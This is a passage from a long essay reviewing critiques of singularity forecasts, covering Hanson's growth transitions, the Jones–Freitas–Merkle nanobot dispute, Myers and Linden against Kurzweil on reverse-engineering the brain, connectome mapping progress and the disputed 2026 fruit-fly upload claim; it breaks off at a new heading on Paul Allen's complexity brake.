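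| Dexterity of a six-year-old | Tying laces, picking up a playing card, feeling for something in a pocket | One such task at most, with a particular object | More tasks, after training on each, but no all-round skill |
| Social understanding of an eight-year-old | Knowing that a mother still believes the chocolate is in the drawer after her son has taken it | No system had the perception for it | Language models solve such puzzles in writing; doing it by watching a family is harder |

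Machines now have two of the four abilities and part of a third. Surprisingly, they learned to reason well about other people's mistaken beliefs before they learned to handle objects skilfully, the reverse of the order in children. Robots have tied shoelaces in the laboratory, but only after people guided them through thousands of demonstrations. When the California company 1X offered a household robot for $20,000, it planned to have its own employees operate the robot remotely when it could not manage alone. Brooks has continued this criticism in his later writing on AI hype.

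His prediction of gradual change has held up well so far. Useful abilities came one at a time over more than a decade, through commercial products, and no single invention produced them all. But he did not say how long his "period" would last, so the prediction is hard to refute. A period could still be short, and someone who expects a fast takeoff would also expect steady improvement beforehand.

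### Hanson's third transition

Hanson's essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, was the most sympathetic to the idea apart from Vinge's, and its argument was the least like Kurzweil's. He ignored inventions and looked at how fast the economy grew, using population as a stand-in for economic output in the distant past. He found long periods of roughly steady growth with abrupt changes between them.

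| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |

Hanson called each change a singularity. He did not count computers as one, because growth from 1950 to 2003 was fairly steady and no single technology left a visible mark on it. If a third change resembled the other two, he wrote, the world economy would soon double in a week to a month. His own figures, a doubling time of 15 years and a speedup of 60 to 250 times, give a slower range of about three weeks to three months.

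Hanson was more tentative about the date. The hunting economy doubled nine times and the farming economy seven, while the industrial economy had already doubled ten times, so on that comparison the next change was overdue. He estimated that animal brains doubled 16 times before humans appeared and took this to suggest a change by about 2075, although six more doublings at 15 years each would run to the late 2090s. Neither date deserves much weight, because there are only two well-documented changes to learn from, and Hanson himself wrote that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue.

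Robin Hanson's explanation of what could cause a jump in economic growth is better than his predicted dates. Most improvements affect one small part of the economy. Even a perfect form of nanotechnology would only make factories cheaper to equip, and manufacturing was less than a tenth of American output. Wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace people at most tasks would matter more than any other invention.

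Hanson pictured tasks as a landscape, with those that people do best on high ground and a rising sea covering those that machines do better. While the sea rises up a slope, it displaces a few workers and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, which is why machines have mostly raised wages. But if many human tasks lie on a plateau, a small further rise floods them all at once. Economic growth would then speed up for three reasons: factories can make machine workers faster than parents can raise children, computers get cheaper faster than the economy grows, and greater use of computers would speed their improvement.

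None of this requires a machine to be smarter than a person or to redesign itself. Hanson was describing an economic singularity without an intelligence explosion, so most of the criticism elsewhere in the issue did not apply to his argument. He did not promise paradise either, because he expected the population of machine minds to grow faster than the economy. Owners of property and machinery would grow rich, but competition would push the machines' wages down to the cost of a tiny body and some electricity. He thought investors might copy only the most docile people.

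Hanson expected the machine workers to be whole brain emulations, computer models built from detailed scans of particular human brains. He thought this was the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century, because engineers could copy a brain without understanding it. He considered it unlikely that Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people had been typing in for 23 years, would soon learn to read on its own. He was right about Cyc, but he did not anticipate that machines would learn to read from enormous quantities of text, without brain scans or a hand-built store of facts.

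The acceleration Hanson predicted has not begun. The world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 2008, a rate that doubles it in roughly 23 years. This does not refute him, since he expected nothing unusual until machines could do most human work.

### Jones against the nanobots

Kurzweil's plan for extending life depended on nanobots in the bloodstream. In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, the British physicist Jones (2008) traced the idea to K. Eric Drexler, whose 1992 book *Nanosystems* described molecular-size factories with rigid cogs, gears and motors. Such a factory would place atoms one by one. A human cell contains about 10¹⁴ atoms and a pancreas at least 80 billion cells, so one machine would never finish building a pancreas. Drexler first proposed a machine that could build copies of itself, and later proposed tiny production lines.

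Jones accepted that complex machinery can work at this scale, because living cells are full of it. The ribosome reads a strand of genetic instructions and assembles a protein to match. He objected to the singularitarians' rigid mechanical designs. At the scale of molecules in warm water, constant collisions shake everything, surfaces stick together, and water behaves like thick syrup. Cells have evolved flexible parts that use the shaking and stickiness, but these same conditions would hinder a rigid gearbox. He concluded that medical nanobots might come but would look more like biology than clockwork, and that the singularitarians' version would not arrive within a century.

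The magazine put this much more strongly. Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* pointed out that the magazine wrote on its contents page that the tiny robots "violate the laws of physics". According to the article's own subtitle, biological nanobots could repair and improve the body.

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who design such machines on paper, sent the editors a nine-point reply, which the magazine did not print. They published it themselves as *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (Freitas and Merkle, 2008). "Diamondoid" means built from diamond-like carbon. They argued that Jones had mistaken research problems they already knew about for fatal ones. Jones answered point by point in February 2009 in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines.

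| Problem | Freitas and Merkle | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in the body stick to the surface | Engineers can coat surfaces to prevent it | The coatings work well in the laboratory but poorly in the body |
| Stray particles jam the gears | The gears will sit in sealed housings | The robot must still let chosen molecules in and out, and nobody has a convincing design for the opening |
| Heat shakes the parts | Diamondoid motors, unlike biological ones, do not need the shaking | It would harm them, and the body cannot be rid of it |
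| Small diamonds turn into graphite | Most do not, if treated properly | Calculations show that some of the smallest would |
| Friction | Rigid surfaces can slide with almost none | Parts this small would be floppy, and the idea needs simulations |

The exchange went deeper than anything in the magazine. Jones's strongest argument was that a nanobot's housing could not seal it off the way a computer chip's does. A chip made in an ultra-clean factory still works in a dusty office because only electrical signals pass in and out, but a nanobot that repaired cells would have to handle the cells' own molecules. Freitas and Merkle's strongest argument was that nobody had yet done any intense research on diamondoid machines, so a lack of results proved little. Jones replied that both men had held research jobs in the field, and that thousands of scientists had worked on closely related problems.

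Jones conceded that none of his objections "amounts to a proof of physical impossibility", which is a much weaker claim than the line on the contents page. His claim that machines limited to cold and a vacuum would have almost no economic importance was also too strong. Readers quoted in *The hard limits of hard nanotech* pointed out that a factory could keep its machines cold and sell products that work at room temperature. Jones thought that processes needing such conditions were very expensive, but high cost does not make them physically impossible.

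Later developments have supported Richard Jones's view. In Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, a later interview, he said he knew of little progress on six technical challenges he had once set Drexler's followers, and that the most active work seemed to have halted around 2008. Nothing like Kurzweil's brain-scanning nanobots is in development, but hundreds of millions of people have received soft nanotechnology in the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. These vaccines travel in tiny balls of fat that assemble themselves and enter cells by imitating natural particles.

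Jones also checked some of Kurzweil's references. *The Singularity Is Near* forecasts nanobots that provide virtual reality, and supports this by citing a paper on transistors that, according to Kurzweil, exchange signals with nerve cells without touching them. Jones found that the researchers had grown the cells directly on the transistors, in a flat layer in a dish. A second paper, on tiny crystals called quantum dots, described how to attach them to nerve cells and only suggested that communication might follow. Readers can check this criticism against the papers, which makes it more damaging than a comparison with religion.

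### Nordmann's grandmother

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, challenged the assumption that progress was speeding up. He compared his life with his grandmother's. She was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and computers. Child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen the information age, the contraceptive pill and the Moon landings.

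A reader replied with a list of well over a hundred innovations since 1957, from heart pacemakers to satellite navigation, and remarked that people forget small changes because there are so many. Neither list settles much, because both men chose their own items, as Modis's sources did. Nordmann was also measuring how much inventions mattered to ordinary lives, while Kurzweil's best data measured computing power. The same reader made a better point, that a history of acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity. Good's argument does not depend on that history.

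Nordmann's second argument was that even real acceleration would not justify extending the curve. In 2002, people using brain–machine interfaces, devices that turn brain signals into computer commands, could send two bits a minute. By 2006 they could send 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute. Enthusiasts extrapolated that by 2020 people would communicate this way as fast as they speak. Nordmann thought they had overlooked the intense concentration each letter took, and that overcoming this would require far more knowledge of how thoughts relate to events in the brain.

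The enthusiasts were wrong about 2020. In 2021, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a paralysed man with electrodes in his brain could write about 18 words a minute by imagining handwriting. Two years later they reported that a woman who had lost intelligible speech could produce 62 words a minute by trying to talk, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. If the trend from 2002 to 2006 had continued, it would have reached the speed of speech by about 2013, so the forecast that Nordmann mocked was more cautious than an extrapolation of that trend.

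The extrapolation failed, but Nordmann was less right about the obstacle. The Stanford researchers got around a limit he had thought critical, and they did not need a theory of thought to do it. They trained software to recognise the brain signals that accompany attempted movements of the hand or mouth. Attempting these movements takes much less concentration than sending one letter at a time.

His explanation of why extravagant forecasts survive is still useful. Specialists are suspicious of bold claims in their own field. But in a project that joins electronics, physiology and cognitive science, the specialists in each field have to take the others' claims on trust, and all of them want the project to succeed, so no one is well placed to object. This would apply to any large interdisciplinary programme, and it is a reason to prefer forecasts that a single field can check.

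### The poll and the chart

The magazine also asked well-known technologists and scientists whether a singularity would occur. Their answers ranged from "never" to a date within some readers' lifetimes.

| Person | Known for | Will it occur? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon Moore | Moore's law; co-founder of Intel | Never | Human abilities include far more than intellect, such as the use of the hands |
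| Steven Pinker | Psychology of language and mind | Never | That people can imagine a future is no evidence that it will come |
| T. J. Rodgers | Founder of Cypress Semiconductor | Never | Knowledge grows exponentially, but without a singularity |
| Jeff Hawkins | Founder of Palm; brain theorist | Never, if it means runaway growth in intelligence | Any such growth meets limits on resources |
| Gordon Bell | Computer designer | In the distant future | Accepted the idea broadly but could not see the steps |
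| Douglas Hofstadter | Author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* | In the distant future | Life and intelligence are more complex than believers think |
| John Casti | Mathematician and modeller of complex systems | Within 70 years | Thought the idea sound and only the timing uncertain |

The magazine also polled others, including the investor Esther Dyson, who was more interested in a singularity that came from biology. Hofstadter's card, printed alongside Koch and Tononi's essay, shows how little a short answer can convey. He doubted that the singularity would happen "in the next couple of centuries", but he expected machines to become conscious, and he thought humans "may well go the way of the dinosaurs" if machines surpassed them. His view of the outcome was closer to Vinge's than to Pinker's.

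Even the word "never" covered different claims. Hawkins expected machines to become more intelligent than people, perhaps quickly, but he denied that their progress would run away. He argued that if a computer could design faster computers, progress would speed up for a while, but the laws of physics would still limit how fast any computer can run, and people would have reached the same limit a little later. This is one of the report's few direct answers to Good's argument, but it works against infinite intelligence, which hardly anyone predicted. An intelligence explosion that stopped at a limit far above the human level would still transform the world, and Hawkins gave no reason to think the limit is lower.

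He also argued that intelligence comes mainly from training, so each machine would have to learn its field slowly, as people do. Hanson's essay contains the counterargument that once one machine has learned a job, its owner can copy it as often as necessary, and "training and education would cost no more than a software update". Companies now do this with language models, training a model once at great expense and then running very many copies.

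Moore's doubt has held up best. He suspected that machines might surpass people intellectually without matching their physical abilities, and manual dexterity is the item on Brooks's list where machines are still furthest behind.

A chart called "Who's Who in the Singularity" sorted prominent figures by their opinions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that it marked him as a true believer, although he gave superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033. His complaint was fair, because the chart had no good place for someone who puts the chance at 30 per cent and thinks that superintelligence will probably not arrive by then, but that the world should prepare for it. Sceptics also had little to say to such people, who already accepted that the forecast was uncertain.

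Jones ran into the same problem online. In the comments under Soft Machines' *Coming soon (or not)*, the transhumanist Michael Anissimov said that he and most people who called themselves singularitarians rejected many of Kurzweil's ideas, including his spiritual ones. Another commenter suggested that the articles would be better if their writers replaced "the singularity" with "Ray Kurzweil's personal ideas". Jones answered that a magazine with a mass readership will naturally address a best-selling author, and that if the author misrepresented the movement, its members should correct him. That justifies the magazine's choice of Kurzweil, but an argument against nanobots still doesn't refute Vinge.

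The magazine repeated the exercise in 2017 under the headline *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*. Brooks, Hanson and Kurzweil took part, and opinions varied as widely as before.

### Vinge's last word

Vinge wrote the final essay, *Signs of the Singularity*. He stood by his 1993 forecast, provided that no great catastrophe came first. He now allowed for two kinds of transition. One, a soft takeoff, would last decades and give people time to guide it, which is close to Brooks's "period".

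In a hard takeoff, a research team's experiment would succeed and the result would transform the world within hours. Gizmodo quoted his two reasons: the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the Internet within minutes in 2003, and the rise of humans, who changed their surroundings far faster than any other animal could. The worm is a poor analogy for an intelligence explosion because it showed only how fast a finished program can spread to existing machines, and each copy was as simple as the first. It is a better analogy for what might happen after someone built a superhuman program.

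Vinge also responded to Horgan and Nordmann's complaint that speculation about the singularity distracts people from real problems. He thought this reasonable for anyone sure the idea was bogus. For everyone else, he argued, a soft takeoff would produce powerful pieces of superintelligence well before the whole, and people who had thought about it in advance could use them better. Like Bostrom's complaint, his argument depends on probabilities, because the charge of distraction weakens as a critic becomes less certain that the singularity is nonsense.

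The issue as a whole disappointed Hanson. He wrote on his blog that the editors had made his opening bolder than his last draft, which said that a great break in history "may" come. He also wrote that only Vinge had responded directly to the other contributors. "Opponents rarely connect to clarify or dissect their disagreements," he complained. Vinge died in 2024, six years before the end of his predicted window.

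## Neuroscientists and biologists on reverse-engineering the brain

Kurzweil's forecast, unlike Vinge's, depended on understanding the brain. It required working models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and the neuroscientists Horgan interviewed gave little reason to expect them. In August 2010 Kurzweil presented a calculation meant to show that the task was smaller than people thought. Over the next three years, biologists and neuroscientists attacked his plan on several grounds.

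### A million lines of code

Kurzweil was speaking at the Singularity Summit, the movement's annual conference. Ganapati explained Kurzweil's reasoning in the *Wired* article *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*. The human genome has three billion pairs of letters. Each pair is one of four kinds and takes two bits to record, which makes six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. Much of the genome is repetitive, and Kurzweil thought compression would reduce it to 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain, which at 25 bytes a line makes a million lines of code. Terrence Sejnowski, who ran a computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

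Kurzweil had used nearly the same figure in his 2002 argument with Kapor. This time it looked like a plan, appearing under a headline that gave 2020 as the deadline for results.

In the furious *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, argued that the genome holds molecular tools and some rules about when cells should use them, not a design for a brain. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote. He explained that a brain forms as billions of cells use those tools while responding to one another and to their surroundings, and that biologists understand only a small part of this process.

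Myers picked proteins from a database to show how little can be learned from a protein's sequence. One of them, RHEB, has 184 amino acids, the units that make up a protein, and he estimated that it would take up about 12 bytes under Kurzweil's compression. Biologists found out what RHEB does by altering it and watching what happened to other proteins, not by working it out from the sequence. Myers's byte count was too low, because most of the compression comes from repeated stretches of DNA outside the genes, and spelling out 184 amino acids takes about 138 bytes. His point still holds, since those 138 bytes would not show what the protein does.

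Kurzweil replied that he had forecast two decades, not one, and only for understanding the brain's "basic principles of operation". He said he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, and had mentioned the genome to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He also estimated that the cerebellum contains about ten billion copies of a small module made of four types of neuron, and that the cortex contains about a billion copies of a more complex module.

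In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers answered that he did not care about the date. He objected that Kurzweil had given no figures for how much scientists already knew about the brain, how much they needed to know or how fast they were learning, so calling progress "exponential" was uninformative. Myers compared the genome argument to counting the transistors in a processor and concluding that operating systems and computer games must be simple. He accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements, but pointed out that each of its pyramidal neurons has its own shape and connections, which the genome does not specify.

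### What the genome limits

Both men appealed to information theory, and it supports each of them in part. In the sense that matters here, the information in an object is the length of the shortest program that would produce it. The Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal, has endless detail, but a few lines of code will draw it. A process that only follows fixed rules cannot add information beyond the rules themselves, however intricate the result. So Myers's objection needs development to take in information from somewhere else, and it does:

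information in a brain ≤ genome + the machinery that reads it + input from the surroundings + chance

Kurzweil's figure of 25 million bytes covers only the genome. He could fairly reply that input from the surroundings is a separate matter, since he had told the summit that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it. Myers made the same point when he joked that a perfect copy of a processor does not come with a free game. But design and training are not fully separate. Kurzweil had claimed that the genome limits the information in a brain "prior to" its interaction with the environment. The neurologist Steven Novella objected in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that no brain exists before that interaction, because the visual cortex needs sight to organise itself and the language areas need speech.

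Chance adds a great deal of information, though most of it may not matter. According to Ganapati, the human cortex has 22 billion neurons and 220 trillion synapses. Identifying one neuron among 22 billion takes about 34 bits, so a list of which neuron each synapse leads to would fill almost a petabyte, nearly 40 million times Kurzweil's figure. The genome cannot contain that list and can set only the rules under which connections form, as Kurzweil had told Kapor.

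Later research has shown roughly how this works in small animals. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, report that the strong connections in one fruit fly's brain mostly match those in another's, as do the numbers of each type of cell. In the mushroom body, which flies use to learn smells, researchers found some wiring that looked close to random, though others have since found patterns in it. Even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses. Kurzweil was therefore right that a compact set of rules produces most of the plan, but Myers was right that the plan leaves out many details.

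Kurzweil's main mistake was to convert bytes of genome into lines of code. The genome is a short description of the brain only because a living cell inside an embryo can read it. To run those 25 million bytes on a computer, a programmer would also have to simulate how an embryo develops, which is what Myers meant when he said that Kurzweil had not grasped the size of the problem. The alternative is to find a short design that skips development. One may exist, since the code that trains a language model is short and the model's abilities come from training, but the model's designers did not find that code in the genome.

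### Data and understanding

Kurzweil's favourite example of misjudged progress was the Human Genome Project. By his account, scientists had sequenced only 1 per cent of the genome halfway through the project's planned fifteen years, and critics said the rest would take centuries. But the amount sequenced was doubling every year, and seven doublings turn 1 per cent into 128 per cent, so the project was on schedule.

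Novella accepted that the Human Genome Project was a good example of exponential growth. But he thought it made Kurzweil's case look stronger than it was, because the last tenth of the genome was no harder to read than the first, whereas each gain in understanding the brain might be harder than the one before. Some parts of the genome were in fact harder to read. When the project announced that it had finished in 2003, about 8 per cent was still missing, mostly long repeats that the machines could not put in order, and another group of scientists did not fill the gap until 2022.

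Novella illustrated diminishing returns with speech recognition, which was barely improving in 2010 but improved enormously once engineers switched to neural networks. A field that seems stuck may just need a new method, so the timing of slow progress is as hard to predict as that of fast progress.

The Human Genome Project also had a known endpoint of three billion letters, which brain science lacks. Myers objected that a penny in the bank does not become a million dollars in twenty years merely because interest is exponential. It would if it doubled every nine months, which is about how often Kurzweil expected computing power per dollar to double. The forecast therefore depends on the rate of growth, and nobody has measured that rate for understanding the brain.

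David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *The Singularity is Far* (2011) that Kurzweil had confused the collection of biological data with biological insight, which was growing along a "stubbornly linear" path. Linden accepted that computers, microscopes and sequencing machines were improving exponentially, and that the mind resides wholly in the nervous system, with no soul or other extra ingredient.

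Linden's evidence came from genetics. When scientists finished sequencing the human genome, nobody could look at it and see what makes people human or how an egg becomes a baby. Linden credited one of the real advances, the discovery that chemical tags on DNA can silence genes, to small laboratories rather than huge data sets. Similarly, he thought the Allen Brain Atlas, which shows where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain, was a wonderful tool that had produced few "Eureka!" moments.

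The distinction is sound, but "linear" is no better defined than "exponential", because Linden had no unit of understanding either. Hanson asked for one on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that economists ought to know if, for example, researchers were 20 per cent of the way and advancing 5 percentage points each decade, because the work would then take another 160 years. Hanson also thought that Linden required too much, since engineers could copy a brain without understanding it. They would need only good models of how each kind of cell responds to its inputs, connected in the right pattern.

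Hanson's reply defends brain emulation in principle, but not Kurzweil's plan. Kurzweil had told the summit that the real objective was "to understand the principle of operation of the brain", and Linden thought that understanding would come slowly. Hanson's version needs only good enough models of the brain's parts. Research on the worm and the fly has begun to test whether those are easier to get.

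Data can also produce useful predictions without much insight. In 2010 Myers named protein folding as an unsolved problem and an obstacle to Kurzweil's forecast. Ten years later Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most proteins from their sequences. It learned from the known shapes of other proteins, without a theory of how a protein folds. Myers had also predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to derive a complete description of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence. He was right, since a protein's shape falls far short of such a description.

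### Volkswagens in a car park

Linden also criticized Kurzweil's proposed nanobots, which would be seven microns across, about half the width of a typical neuron's cell body. He compared the nanobot to a Volkswagen Beetle and the brain to a multi-storey car park packed with large off-road vehicles, half an inch apart, with the gaps filled by cables that the vehicles need. The nanobot would have to move through the brain without damaging it, carry its own power supply, avoid the immune cells that swallow intruders, and not disturb the activity it was meant to measure.

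Comparing a seven-micron robot between brain cells to a Volkswagen Beetle in a half-inch gap gets the scale about right. If a Beetle about four metres long represents seven microns, half an inch represents about 22 nanometres, which is close to the real gap between brain cells. The robot is about 300 times as wide as that gap.

Kurzweil had a partial answer. He expected nanobots to travel through the brain's capillaries and scan from inside them, which would avoid pushing through densely packed tissue. But capillaries are only about five to ten microns wide. Red blood cells bend to squeeze through the narrow ones, which a stiff seven-micron robot would block. A robot that did fit would still have to read individual synapses through the vessel wall, and nobody has a method for doing so. Linden said that the problems were enormous and that the 2020s were "coming up fast", but he did not call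 any of this impossible.

### Nicolelis and the uncomputable brain

Linden objected to the timetable, but Miguel Nicolelis, a Duke University neuroscientist known for connecting brains to machines, said that engineers would never manage to copy the brain. At a scientific meeting in Boston in February 2013, he dismissed the singularity as hot air and said that the brain "is not computable". He argued that consciousness arises from unpredictable interactions among billions of cells, and he compared predicting it to predicting the stock market.

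Comparing the brain to the stock market confuses predicting a system with simulating it. Forecasters cannot predict the stock market because small changes have large effects and because they do not know everything that traders know. The weather is hard to predict for similar reasons, yet computers simulate it every day. A simulated storm diverges from the real one within a week or two, but it still behaves like a storm. A copied brain might likewise diverge from the original and still be able to think.

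"Not computable" in the mathematical sense is a much stronger claim, that no program could produce the right answer even with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that such problems exist. One is to decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Physicists know of no process in nature that solves a problem of this kind, so for Nicolelis to be right, the brain would have to be the first known example. The fact that brains use continuous quantities, such as voltages, while computers use rounded numbers is weak support for his claim, because neurons are noisy and any precision past a certain number of decimal places is lost in the noise.

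Singularity Weblog's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* introduces the "relativistic brain theory," which Nicolelis later developed with Cicurel, a mathematician, to support the claim. They hold that brains handle a kind of information, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, that no Turing machine can process. They also offer 23 predictions that others could use to prove them wrong, which is better practice than most people in this dispute have followed. However, Gödel's theorem does little to support their theory. It shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, but nobody has shown that people are free of the same limitation.

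His own experiments slightly weaken his argument. In one, a monkey moved a virtual body on a screen using only its brain activity, which worked because software could compute the intended movement from the recorded signals. This covers a small part of what a brain does, but anyone who claims that no engineering can reproduce the brain has to explain where the computable part ends.

Nicolelis's criticism of particular projects was better supported. The magazine Noema reports that he criticized the Human Brain Project, which the European Union began funding in 2013. The project's founder, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a human brain could be simulated within ten years. The project ended in 2023 without simulating one.

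### Boyden's missing motive

Edward Boyden, a neuroengineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did not object to machine intelligence, and as a student he had wanted to build a robot scientist. In *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009), he questioned Good's assumption that a machine able to design a better machine would want to do so. Without that motivation, he argued, it would not start an intelligence explosion. A very intelligent machine might reflect that nothing lasts, not even the Sun, and play video games instead. It might also see too many possible actions to choose among them, or satisfy its drives with something absorbing that achieved nothing, as people do with drugs.

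Boyden used a mathematical example to argue that feedback alone does not show whether a society of intelligent machines would keep improving or level off. An intelligence explosion is a process that feeds its output back in as the next input. Repeatedly squaring 1.1 gives numbers that grow without limit, while repeatedly taking its square root gives numbers that approach 1, which is called a fixed point because its square root is also 1. He thought that human society might have a fixed point too, with everyone watching videos for ever.

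Boyden's objection that capable machines might lose interest is rare among replies to singularity claims because it addresses Good's mechanism for an intelligence explosion rather than growth curves. Its weakness is that every capable machine would have to lose interest to prevent an explosion, while builders would discard the idle machines and copy the ones that worked. A machine with a goal would also have a reason to pass it on, because a successor with a different goal would not pursue it. Boyden advises engineers to discover how to build in lasting motivation before it is needed, but this advice is not a prediction that they will fail.

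### What researchers have mapped

Boyden's laboratory later invented expansion microscopy, one of the more promising ways to map a brain. It swells preserved tissue until an ordinary light microscope can pick out details that were previously too small to see. Most connectomes still come from an older, slower method, in which technicians cut a brain into slices thousands of times thinner than a sheet of paper, photograph every slice with an electron microscope, and use AI to follow each neuron from one image to the next. People then correct the AI's mistakes.

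| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About 300 | Complete; the first map came out in 1986 |
| Fruit fly larva | About 3,000 | Complete, 2023 |
| Adult fruit fly, female brain | 139,255 | Complete, 2024 |
| Adult fruit fly, male brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | Complete, 2026 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain |
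| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain |

In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, gave mapping the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and recording the firing of all its neurons as an example of "asking for the impossible". Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close to doing this in a mouse. They recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then spent twelve days cutting that part of its brain into nearly 28,000 slices. Five microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, but people have checked only some of the neurons.

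MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the labour of checking the whole of the latest fly map at the equivalent of 44 years of one person's work. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take about 23 million years of one person's work, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. AI has been cutting the labour quickly, so the real figure would be far lower, but nobody knows by how much.

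Kurzweil would count doublings instead. Going from the male fly to a human means scaling up by a factor of about 516,000, or nineteen doublings, compared with seven for the second half of the genome project. If maps keep growing at the average pace since the worm's in 1986, each doubling takes more than four years and a human connectome arrives early in the next century. If they keep growing at the pace since the larva's in 2023, it arrives before 2040. Both dates are extrapolated from the same few animals, too few to determine which is more accurate.

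### A map is not a brain

A human connectome would not be enough to reverse-engineer the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them by the same internal causes. A language model trained on somebody's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory the diary omits, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

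By this standard, nobody has emulated any animal, not even the worm, whose wiring biologists have had for forty years. The OpenWorm project began in 2011 and can reproduce basic crawling. The main obstacle is that researchers still lack the good models of individual cells that Hanson had said emulation would need. An electron microscope shows where a synapse is but little about its strength or the chemicals it uses. Researchers have stimulated worm neurons one at a time and watched the others respond, across more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often departed from the wiring diagram because some chemicals spread between cells without crossing a synapse.

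To measure how cells behave, scientists have to record them in a living animal. At best, they have recorded about half the neurons of a worm at once and about 80 per cent of the brain of a young zebrafish, too slowly to catch every electrical pulse. In mice they reach about 1 per cent. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording to keep lagging behind the mapping of brain structure, because scientists can keep a dead brain under a microscope for years, but not a living one. They hope to learn how structure determines function in small animals, then apply the rules to larger brains. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

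Researchers have made progress on parts of the problem. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. A model of the whole fly brain that treats each neuron as a very simple unit can predict which neurons respond to the taste of sugar and which trigger grooming. This result is modest evidence against Linden's view, since the predictions came largely from a huge data set.

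### The fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, appeared to go much further. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Andregg (2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from a connectome with synapse counts for each connection, a record of which neurons excite or inhibit others, and a simple model of how a neuron fires. A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding beside a flickering brain, and millions of people saw the claim.

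According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, Eon's fly brain model did much less than its video suggested. Eon read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and turned it into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". A separate model of the body, which could already walk and groom, carried them out. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into movement, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script that made the simulated fly groom when it was dusty and eat when it found sugar would have produced much the same video. Eon admitted most of this in its technical write-up, but few people read it.

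Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected a fly's virtual body to the connectome of a worm, and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. If a worm's brain of some 300 neurons can drive a fly's legs, a walking virtual fly is no evidence that a fly's brain is in the computer. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and one of Zanichelli's co-authors, conceded that the company did not have a full copy of a fly. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed tests of whether an emulation has succeeded.

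Kurzweil had expected working models of the whole human brain by about now and scanning nanobots within the next three or four years, but neither is close. He gave Myers a milder forecast, that scientists would understand the brain's basic principles by about 2030. Novella noticed that this forecast is hard to prove wrong, because one could claim at almost any point that it had come true.

Meta, Stanford University and the brain-implant company Neuralink have recently released or begun building large neural networks trained on recordings of human or mouse brains. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes a dispute between Brunton and the researcher Patrick Mineault over whether a model that predicts brain activity also explains it, a question close to the distinction Linden drew in 2011. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of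 human* (2026) reports doubts about whether Stanford's planned "digital twin" of the human brain is feasible or useful. The scientists plan to spend five years collecting the data, which would take them past 2030.

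## Paul Allen's complexity brake and Ray Kurzweil's reply

Linden wrote that insight into the brain was growing only linearly, but he did not explain why. In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, proposed an explanation. Allen had founded the Seattle institute that made the mouse brain atlas Linden admired. He and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist at his company Vulcan, wrote *The Singularity Isn't Near* for *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that brain science gets harder as it goes deeper, and that nobody could write the software for a singularity without that science.

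### The argument in steps

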